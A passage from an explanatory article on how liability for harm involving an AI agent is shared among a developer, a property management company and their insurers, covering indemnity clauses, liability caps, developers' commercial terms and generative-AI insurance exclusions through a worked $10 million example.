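A developer's contract might similarly require the management company to cover any claim that arises from how it used the agent. Under reallocation, the developer would pay the tenant $3.75 million and then demand that money back from the management company, leaving the management company with the entire $10 million loss. The clause protects the developer only to the extent that the management company can pay. Courts also tend to read such clauses narrowly if they would make one business pay for another's negligence, so the wording has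 to be clear.

**Liability caps** limit what one party to a contract can recover from the other. Suppose the management company paid the developer $200,000 over the past year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. The tenant collects her whole $10 million from the management company. Without the cap, the management company could seek $3.75 million from the developer in contribution. If the cap covers that claim, the management company can recover only $200,000 and bears the other $9.8 million.

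Large AI developers' terms for business customers have followed this pattern. In 2025, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard commercial terms generally capped liability at the fees a customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Each company promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but that promise would not cover a tenant's injuries. Customers had to cover some claims arising from their use of the service. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small landlord probably cannot.

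None of these terms binds the tenant, so the $200,000 cap does not limit what she can recover from the developer. Similarly, under European Union rules, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but this does not stop companies from dividing the cost among themselves.

### Insurance

Insurance often determines what a victim can collect from a company, though it does not change what the company owes. A general liability policy, the standard type for businesses, covers many bodily injury claims. The rule against insuring intentional harm would not normally stop the management company from using its policy, because it did not intend the attack.

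Other exclusions might bar coverage. Policies for bars and apartment buildings often exclude claims arising from assault, including claims that the business carelessly failed to prevent one. In January 2026, the organization that drafts many American insurers' standard forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. An insurer that added it to the management company's policy could argue that the tenant's injuries arose from the agent's output.

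Many policies still do not mention AI. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, calls this "silent AI" and cites an estimate that it accounts for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI risks. Such a policy may cover an AI-related loss under its ordinary terms, but the insurer did not charge for that risk, so it has a reason to dispute the claim. Anat Lior told Douglas she does not expect broad exclusions for AI like those that preceded cyber insurance, because AI has so many uses. The new forms allow insurers to exclude AI, but they do not show how many insurers will do so.

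When one company's insurance fails to cover its share of the damages, another company can end up paying it. Suppose the management company can pay only $2 million because its insurer has refused the claim. In a state with several liability, the tenant would collect that $2 million plus $1.5 million from the developer, and lose the other $6.5 million. Under reallocation, the developer could have to cover whatever the management company could not pay, which would raise the developer's bill from $3.75 million to $8 million. A developer in such a state would have a good reason to check that its customers are insured before letting them connect its model to people's front doors.
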